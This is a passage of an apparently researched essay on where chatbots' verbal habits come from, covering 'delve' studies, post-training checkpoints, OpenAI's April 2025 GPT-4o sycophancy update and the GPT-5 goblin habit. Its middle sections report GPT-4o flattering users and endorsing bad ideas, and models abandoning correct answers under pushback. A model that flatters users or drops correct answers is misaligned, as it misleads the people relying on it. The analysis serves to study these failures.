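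The researchers therefore checked the 50 words against ChatGPT's own writing. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from its summaries. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had. "Delves" rose most steeply in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.4 occurrences per million words, and appeared 183 times per million in ChatGPT's abstracts. The researchers used their own judgement to decide which increases counted as unexplained, but the comparison with ChatGPT's text is a separate check. It provides good evidence that ChatGPT overuses these words and that scientists' use of ChatGPT has spread them.

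### Ruling out other causes

The first study lists several possible causes, which could also act together:

- the text from which ChatGPT first learned to predict words
- the example dialogues used in fine-tuning
- the model's architecture
- algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens
- an association between these words and scientific writing in particular
- human feedback
- settings such as temperature

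OpenAI has not released ChatGPT's training text, so Juzek and Ward looked at the kinds of text it probably contained. "Delves" appeared at most 3.2 times per million words in Wikipedia, arXiv abstracts, and a collection of mostly news text, so ChatGPT was not simply matching the word's normal frequency. These counts are little evidence about the fine-tuning dialogues, which they could not examine. If enough of the example answers in those dialogues began with "This article delves into", the model could have learned the habit before any rater compared two answers.

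The researchers wanted to test the effect of architecture and algorithms by building several versions of a language model, but could not afford to. They used Meta's Llama 2 instead, which comes in a base version and a Chat version that has had fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured each version's entropy per word on the human abstracts and on ChatGPT's rewritten ones. Lower entropy means the model is more certain about the text. In an appendix, they repeat the test on two later generations of Llama.

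| | Base, human text | Base, ChatGPT text | Chat, human text | Chat, ChatGPT text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.616 | 1.633 | 1.051 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 | 1.862 | 1.928 | 1.174 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.854 | 1.838 | 1.731 | 1.653 |

Llama 2's base version predicted human writing with slightly more certainty than ChatGPT's, while its Chat version predicted ChatGPT's with clearly more certainty. The two versions share an architecture, so the change must come from post-training. The test can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF, because both happened between the two versions. It also measures whole abstracts, so the Chat version's greater certainty may come from ChatGPT's sentence structure and not from "delve", as Juzek and Ward acknowledge.

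The pattern is also much weaker in the later models. Post-training lowered entropy by 0.18 more on ChatGPT's text than on human text in Llama 2, but by only 0.08 more in Llama 3 and 0.06 more in Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 base model already had lower entropy on ChatGPT's abstracts, perhaps because its training text included some of ChatGPT's writing.

### Asking people in India

The first study also tested the RLHF explanation on people. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote pairs of short abstracts about the same research, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 participants in India and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred. The 607 ratings left after exclusions slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant.

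In half of the pairs, the first sentence of one abstract contained "delve" or a form of it. Participants chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time in those pairs, significantly more often than chance. In the other pairs they chose it 48% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to associate "delve" with chatbots. If so, the test was run too late to show whether raters liked the word when OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

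Forcing the words into the text also made the writing worse. One abstract referred to "the advancements in comprehending the relationship" between blood pressure and recovery from spinal injury. A participant could easily reject that sentence without disliking any single word.

### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

In the follow-up, Juzek and Ward used a model's output to identify its preferred words. They gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them, which produced more than two million words per version. The Instruct version, which had gone through post-training, used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did. It also used all but one of those words more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

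The method takes little compute and needs only the released weights. Later researchers have added controls. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human openings, kept only continuations close in length to the original text, and filtered out broken text from the base models. Pangram, the best of the AI-text detectors they tried, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of those from the base models. This suggests that a recognisable chatbot style arises during post-training, at least in the open models they tested.

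The comparison cannot show which part of post-training is responsible. Llama Instruct had gone through instruction tuning, tool-use training, safety training and DPO. Juzek and Ward group DPO with RLHF as "learning from human feedback" (LHF), and they attribute the new vocabulary to LHF because none of the other differences is known to cause overuse of particular words. That is a reasonable working guess, but few people had tested the alternatives.

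### How the score works, and where it goes wrong

To choose texts for a second experiment, the authors gave each word an LHF-Score. If B is the word's frequency per million in the base model's text and I is its frequency in the Instruct model's, then

LHF-Score = (1/1000) × 100 × (I − B) / B

A word's score is the percentage increase in its frequency divided by 1,000. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, an increase of about 2,800%, so its score is 2.8. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

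Dividing by B makes the score very sensitive to small changes in B when the base model hardly used a word. "Nuanced" has the highest score, 8.3, because it rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million. But 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the base model's entire output. If the base model had happened to use the word twice, the score would have been about half as high. Of the 19 words in the published table of the largest increases, 14 have that same base frequency. They include "theanine", an amino acid found in tea, and "radar", which the Instruct model repeated when an abstract was about radar. The score is also undefined for words the base model never used.

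"Nuanced" is certainly more common in the Instruct model's output, since a rise from one occurrence to about a hundred is very unlikely to be chance. But its weight is so large that a single "nuanced" could by itself put an abstract in the experiment's high-scoring group, where total scores averaged 7.2.

### A preference of 52.4% to 47.6%

Llama Instruct used lists of keywords to write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too long or too short. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a low-scoring version with a high-scoring one of almost the same length.

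The researchers also discarded every version that contained any of the 21 words from the first study, so nobody in the second experiment judged a text with "delve" in it. This was sensible after the Indian participants' reaction, but it means the result applies to "delve" only by analogy.

The 400 recruits came from English-speaking parts of the Global South, because technology companies often hire raters there. Of these, 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. This only loosely matches even the best-documented group of raters, InstructGPT's, roughly half of whom were Filipino or Bangladeshi. It was unknown who had rated answers for Llama, the model in the experiment.

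Each participant was meant to judge 20 pairs. The researchers excluded 187 people, of whom 158 failed an attention check, 18 answered too fast and 11 completed too few items. This left 4,039 ratings of a possible 8,000. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time.

Removing careless answers is normal, but it matters more than usual here. One of the paper's explanations is that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer. The people who clicked through too quickly may have been the most like those raters, and the experiment left them out. The real effect could therefore be larger than 52.4% suggests, but the excluded ratings could also have been random, and the published results don't show which.

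The main statistical test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. If they were independent, a result this far from an even split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, which they report as overwhelmingly significant, with a z-score of 33. But that z-score measures the distance from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a z-score of 1.5 against an even split. The true preference could plausibly be from 49% to 55%.

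Participants seemed to dislike texts containing "nuanced", the word with the highest score. They chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", may have stood out as a chatbot's word. The result is still awkward for the hypothesis, because "nuanced" had the largest measured increase.

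The paired abstracts also differed in more than a few words, because Llama wrote each one separately. One abstract in a pair may have been clearer or had a better last sentence. Juzek and Ward saw no obvious pattern of this kind when they looked through the pairs, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. A stricter test would change one word in an otherwise identical text, but it would need many more ratings to detect a small effect.

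### Could so small a preference matter?

A preference this small could have a large effect if the KL penalty was weak. By the earlier formula for the best policy, a split of 52.4 to 47.6 multiplies the odds of the favoured text by about 2.6 when beta is 0.1 and by about 120 when beta is 0.02. "Underscore" became 29 times as common in Llama's Instruct version, which is between those two figures. However, the measured preference is for whole abstracts with several favoured words, so the preference for any one word is probably smaller. Training would also magnify a slight dislike, so if the true figure were 49%, the words would become rarer.

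The calculation shows that the hypothesis is possible but adds no evidence for it. Reward models also don't seem to favour unusual words in general. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models score individual tokens. In answers to a prompt about the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more frequent words, and seven did so even for the worst thing. One-token answers are very different from scientific abstracts, but a reward model that favoured "delve" would have to do so despite this tendency.

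Later papers differ in how confidently they describe the evidence. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says Juzek and Ward concluded that preference training is the most likely cause of chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on chatbots' habit of correcting a claim for emphasis, notes more accurately that the first study left the question open. It also points out that extending the explanation from single words to whole constructions is an inference.

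### Did "delve" come from African English?

In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT might have learned "delve" from raters in Africa, because the word is more common in Nigerian English. This would explain why this particular word spread and why many British and American readers found it odd.

Juzek and Ward checked the claim against the International Corpus of English, which has samples from different countries, and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any one variety. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that ChatGPT simply writes as Nigerians do, because words used about as often as ChatGPT uses them would have stood out. It is weaker evidence against a modest difference, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. "Delves" appears less than once per million words in Wikipedia, so a sample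 might contain one example or none, and even a word twice as common in Nigeria could easily be missed.

The rating experiments don't support the dialect claim either. The Indian participants disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", and the mostly African group never saw the word. Neither experiment included a comparison group from Britain or the United States, so neither could have shown that dialect caused a preference. Raters can also favour words they never use themselves, for instance because the words sound educated.

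Juzek and Ward suggest the raters' age as another possible cause. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so training may have accelerated a change already under way. To separate the effects of dialect, age and haste, researchers would need to show the same texts to groups that differ in only one of these respects.

A fixed dialect also does not easily explain why the models' favourite words change. When the authors repeated their writing test with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 occurrences per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. They suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have grown tired of "delve", though small differences between the two tests could also have contributed. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models such as DeepSeek and GPT-5 favour "via"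 and "beyond" in paper titles. If raters' English were the main cause, the raters or their English would have had to change just as quickly.

### Separate checkpoints give different answers

By 2026, researchers could use open models to study supervised fine-tuning and preference training separately. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". Parikh then asked each checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B the same question about 200 times. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models, including three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, use "rather than" when they write research papers. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) followed a Mandarin phrase meaning "not X, but Y" through five families of open models.

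| Habit | Models | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking "serendipity" | Olmo 3.1 32B | Up from 0% to 14% | Down to 7% | Down to 2% |
| "Rather than" in papers | Tülu 3 8B | Rare; no base model for comparison | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mandarin "not X, but Y" | Five families, two with DPO checkpoints | Up in all five | Up in both | Not measured |

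The example of "serendipity" shows that supervised fine-tuning can introduce a favourite word and that preference training can then make it less common. This weakens the assumption that only preference training could plausibly cause such habits, at least for single-word answers. Two smaller models, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage of training, so the same kind of training does not always produce it.

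Parikh could also search Olmo's training data, where only 395 of the 2.15 million supervised examples contain "serendipity". Some of the examples that teach the model to use tools feature a made-up random-word generator, which returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. These examples are a plausible source, but Parikh did not test this by removing them and retraining the model.

Open data can also reveal connections that a word's meaning does not suggest. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to elaborately worded requests with code the user did not ask for, which the paper attributes to this pattern in the data.

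Zamaraeva and colleagues tested raters' preference for "rather than" on real preference data, without recruiting anyone. In two datasets of human choices, answers containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length. By comparison, the 52.4% result corresponds to odds only 10% above even. The dataset results are still correlations, since answers with the phrase may be better in other ways. The researchers also had four reward models score sentences with a "rather than" clause and versions with a neutral clause of the same length. All four gave the "rather than" versions higher scores, although the clauses also differed in content.

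Even so, training on data that favours a phrase does not guarantee that a model will use it more. In Tülu 3's preference data, which GPT-4o had rated, the phrase raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 9%. Yet the model used it in only a minority of its papers before DPO, and no more consistently afterwards. Zamaraeva and colleagues had only one sample of each paper per stage and found few uses of the phrase, so they could have missed a small rise.

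The Mandarin phrase fits the preference explanation best. It became more common at the DPO stage in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, and in their preference data the chosen answers contained it 15% and 27% more often than the rejected ones, respectively. But its use had already increased during supervised fine-tuning, and Peng and colleagues stress that their comparison is observational.

Open models may also be poor substitutes for commercial ones because many of them barely have these habits, and their training recipes may lack whatever causes the habits. Ten of the 12 checkpoints that Peng and colleagues tested used the Mandarin phrase less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. People used it 0.9 times, and five commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that recent GPT and Claude models use "rather than" far more than the open model Tülu 3 does.

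Peng and colleagues describe the experiment that could show whether preference training makes a model overuse a phrase. Researchers would start from one supervised checkpoint, edit the preference pairs so that the two responses in each differ only in that phrase, and train with several random seeds. They could run the same experiment for "delve" on an open model, but only OpenAI could run it on ChatGPT. OpenAI has since traced a different word habit in its own models.

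## Two explanations from inside OpenAI: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI has published explanations for two unwanted habits in its models. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. From late 2025, the company's GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins in answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's investigators could examine the reward signals, the training data and ChatGPT's outputs, while outsiders studying "delve" had to work with substitutes for this evidence. The investigators found a plausible cause for each habit but published no experiment testing either explanation.

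### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. Late on Sunday, the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

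The fullest account of the training is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025. After supervised fine-tuning, the company runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it did not publish the weights.

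The April update combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the existing rewards score an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.6. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4, so a developer who tested the changes separately would see nothing wrong. With both, it trails by 0.2. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the best policy favours the honest answer by about 55 to 1 with one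 change and the flattering answer by about 7 to 1 with both.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It therefore had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because a model that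 had learned to please its users would do well on both.

OpenAI writes that expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which, according to their sources, found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company released the update because its metrics were good.

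### How much the explanation establishes

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. A few days later, it wrote that the update had introduced an additional signal based on those ratings. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, but it did not explain the difference.

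The newspaper account is more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they don't describe how the teams established this. They also report that GG, the March update that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and GG was one of them. A reward signal introduced in late April could explain why HH was worse than GG, but not why GG already flattered people.

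To isolate the cause, OpenAI could have removed one change at a time and retrained the model each time. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight models. Some of these may already have existed, since the company tests many adjustments independently before combining them. Running a new sycophancy test on the saved versions would have taken fairly little compute, but OpenAI has published no such results.

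Blank and colleagues trained 15 DPO models on the same prompts, changing only which two models had written the preferred and rejected answers. The logarithm of the ratio between those two models' rates of caving accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models caved.

Memory can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of the wrong person made little difference. Real memories are less tidy than these profiles,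 but some of the flattery that users saw in April 2025 may have come from memory rather than training.

### Does preference data reward agreement?

OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Outsiders can't check this because the company has not released its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but they can check public preference datasets for the same tendency. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to judge how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim warranted that agreement. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

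The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
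| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement overall, but only slightly, and often where the user was right. This weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. The most relevant exception for GPT-4o is Chatbot Arena, whose voters are ordinary users, like the people who click a thumbs button in ChatGPT. They favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong. Their preference for agreement was also twice as strong for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it was much weaker.

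Raters show a similar preference when they judge personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice in three other datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters may like a sympathetic tone without wanting to be told that they are right.

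Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such preferences would change a model. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse a user's mistake. Let the gap be the average reward for those answers minus the average reward for answers that correct it. When training is weak, meaning that beta is large, p changes by about

p(1 − p) × gap / beta

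With a gap of 0.2 and beta at 1, a model that endorses the mistake half the time would do so about 5 percentage points more often. A model that endorses it 2% of the time would barely change, because it rarely produces the answers that earn the higher reward.

The sign of the gap depends on both how many comparisons favour agreement and how strongly raters feel in each. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% prefer it in the tenth. The log-odds are about +0.2 in each of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth, so the average is negative. A reward model that fitted these preferences would favour correction, even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons. The figures in the table only count wins, so they can't show whether a reward model trained on the data would favour agreement or correction.

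Shapira and colleagues therefore tested public reward models directly. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from a separate model, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some subjects and less on others.

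They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people may prefer answers that reflect their misconceptions. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. The conjecture is untested, and the datasets in the table differ in too many respects to confirm or refute it.

### Conflicting evidence from open checkpoints

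Sycophancy may also come from other stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The supervised models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from Olmo's final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

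Blank and colleagues had found that caving more than doubled at Olmo's preference stage. In Yang and colleagues' test, which measured how often the model abandoned correct answers, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% at that stage. The test used mathematical and medical questions, with objections that escalated from plain disagreement to a citation. The supervised model already gave way so often under this pressure that the rate had less room to rise.

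*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) offers a broader reason for such conflicts. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim placed in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer after the user objected was rare in base models but present in every post-trained one.

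How often a model changes its answer can also mislead, because it depends on the model's confidence. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead as the logarithm of its own answer's probability divided by that of the suggested answer. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 80% and 10% has a lead of 2.1, and one that gives them 98% and 0.5% has a lead of 5.3. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 3 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although it influences both equally. Post-training tends to make models more confident, so a model may change its answer less often even if the user's opinion influences it just as much.

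Supervised data can carry preferences too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of it came from larger models that had been through preference training themselves. In any case, sycophancy already in the base model can't easily explain why GPT-4o got noticeably worse between March and April. The change must have come from something OpenAI altered, and the thumbs signal is still one of several plausible causes.

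### From a 175% rise to one personality

The search for the goblins' origin is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, begins with the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

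The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities. The system prompt for the one called Nerdy asked for "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

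(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. As OpenAI argues, a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the ratio alone doesn't show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy prompt itself encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. A third of the word's uses also came from the other personalities and the default.

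### The reward audit

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This is much better evidence than the traffic figures, because comparing answers to the same task rules out the topic as an explanation. But its strength is hard to judge, because OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, chance would be an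 even less likely explanation. But if OpenAI searched several reward signals, it would be less surprising for one to stand out by chance.

The audit also compared whole answers. Those that mentioned goblins may have had livelier jokes throughout, and a reward for playfulness might have favoured the jokes. The model could still learn to write about goblins, because training reinforces every word of a rewarded answer. OpenAI could have tested whether the reward favoured the creature itself by replacing "goblin" with "problem" or "hamster" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

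OpenAI also does not explain why responses that mentioned creatures received higher rewards. It does not say whether the scores came from human raters, a reward model trained on their choices, or an AI grader following written criteria, so it is unclear whether human feedback produced the goblins.

If an AI grader was responsible, the problem may have been how its criteria defined a nerdy personality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed something similar with sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with each set of criteria, and separately with criteria that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was higher with the original criteria for all 20 values, by 3 points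 on average and by 6 for supportiveness. They had picked these values because they expected this effect. When they chose values at random, inappropriate agreement was higher with the original criteria for some values and lower for others.

### How goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the model received the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, its researchers tracked mentions of goblins during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions had risen from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the prompt, they would have risen from about 0.1 to 0.3 per thousand answers without it.

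This is good evidence of transfer, although something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. If both rates tripled, the ratio between them stayed the same, so this stretch of training did not create the 78-fold difference. That difference must have come mainly from the prompt, the people who chose it or earlier training, so it does not measure how strongly the reward favoured goblins.

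In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when such a habit spreads. They generated thousands of answers containing goblins, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on them separately under each of 15 system prompts. One prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They repeated this with sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and short reasoning, producing 120 models in all.

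The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant". Habits tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when the model's internal state under that prompt was further from its state with no system prompt. The average correlation between this distance and confinement was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Models trained with the Nerdy opening line mentioned goblins mostly when that prompt was present. The rate was 62 percentage points higher with it than with the other prompts. OpenAI used a different measure, which may explain why its finding seems to contradict this one. Averaged over three of the training prompts, Zhao and colleagues' models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% without it, a ratio of about 160. OpenAI's 78-fold difference is of the same order. When a chatbot has hundreds of millions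 of users, a habit can annoy people even if it is rare outside its original setting.

Earlier training also mattered. When the researchers taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under one of the three system prompts, it mentioned goblins in 68% of answers to other prompts. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a personality that seems isolated in one stage may not stay isolated in the next. However, these were small models trained to imitate goblin-filled answers, while OpenAI's model learned from a reward.

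### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI proposes that the habit also spread through its training data. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. The company then uses some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. These examples make the next model more likely to mention goblins, even without the Nerdy prompt and its reward.

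A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data supports part of this account. The search found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not publish the counts or say how many of the examples came from models trained with the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop shows that the personality's prompt had been drawing out the habit, but it is little evidence of how the model learned the habit, because the model's weights had not changed. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the habit had clearly persisted without the prompt.

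GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have learned the habit from the recycled outputs, from the Nerdy reward itself or from both. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If a later model mentions goblins less often, it will be unclear which change was responsible. The evidence is still correlational, because OpenAI has not reported retraining a model without the Nerdy reward while keeping everything else the same.

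### What outsiders could see

Some users had noticed ChatGPT mentioning goblins and other creatures for at least a year, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, and after GPT-5.4 came out some complained that "goblin" appeared in almost every conversation. These mentions attracted wider attention in late April 2026, when people found OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in the open code of Codex. The instructions twice told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

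People immediately tried to reproduce the habit. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests, with ten attempts per question. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's account does not mention, showed the strongest preference for them. It chose "goblin" in eight of ten attempts when asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". The writer concluded that the results counted against RLHF as the cause, since a habit learned that way should have appeared in the tests.

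The conclusion was reasonable but depended on the wrong test. OpenAI's models had started using goblin metaphors in longer answers, and the test asked for only one word, which left no room for a metaphor. Ten attempts are also too few to detect something rare. If one answer in 200 mentions a goblin, ten attempts will miss it 95% of the time. LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had far more data. It plotted how often the creature words appeared in its own traffic and confirmed that they had become more common across GPT models.

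The same post collects early guesses about the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had overemphasised their feedback. After OpenAI published its explanation, a commenter said he was right. He was right that the cause lay in the reward, but OpenAI never mentioned raters.

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in the GPT-5 series |
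|---|---|---|
| Evidence OpenAI described | The combined changes, test results and user feedback | Traffic by personality, reward scores, mentions during training and supervised data |
| Figures published about the cause | None | Shares of responses and mentions, and the audit result |
| Retraining without the suspected cause | None published | None published |
| What outsiders could check | The behaviour, for a few days, and other organisations' preference data | The Codex instructions and the words in models' answers |
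| What only OpenAI could check | Thumbs ratings, reward weights and versions with single changes | Reward scores, the reused examples and traffic by personality |

The goblin explanation is more convincing, partly because the habit was much easier to measure. A program can count a word in millions of answers and compare the scores of answers with and without it. Flattery has no such marker, because whether a phrase is sycophantic depends on what it praises. "That's a great idea" may be sycophantic as a reply to the user who proposed a soggy cereal cafe to GPT-4o in April 2025, but accurate as a reply to someone with a better business idea.

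OpenAI also had more to lose from explaining the flattery than the goblins. By May 2025 the company was answering for a failed release, and a detailed account might have shown how much weight it gave to keeping users happy. The goblins were mostly harmless, and explaining them made a charming story. In both cases, outsiders have to trust OpenAI's choice of what evidence to publish. They also can't tell whether its investigators overlooked another cause. Researchers can measure such oversights only when they have planted the cause themselves.

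## What access to the training data lets an investigator find: a model with a planted objective

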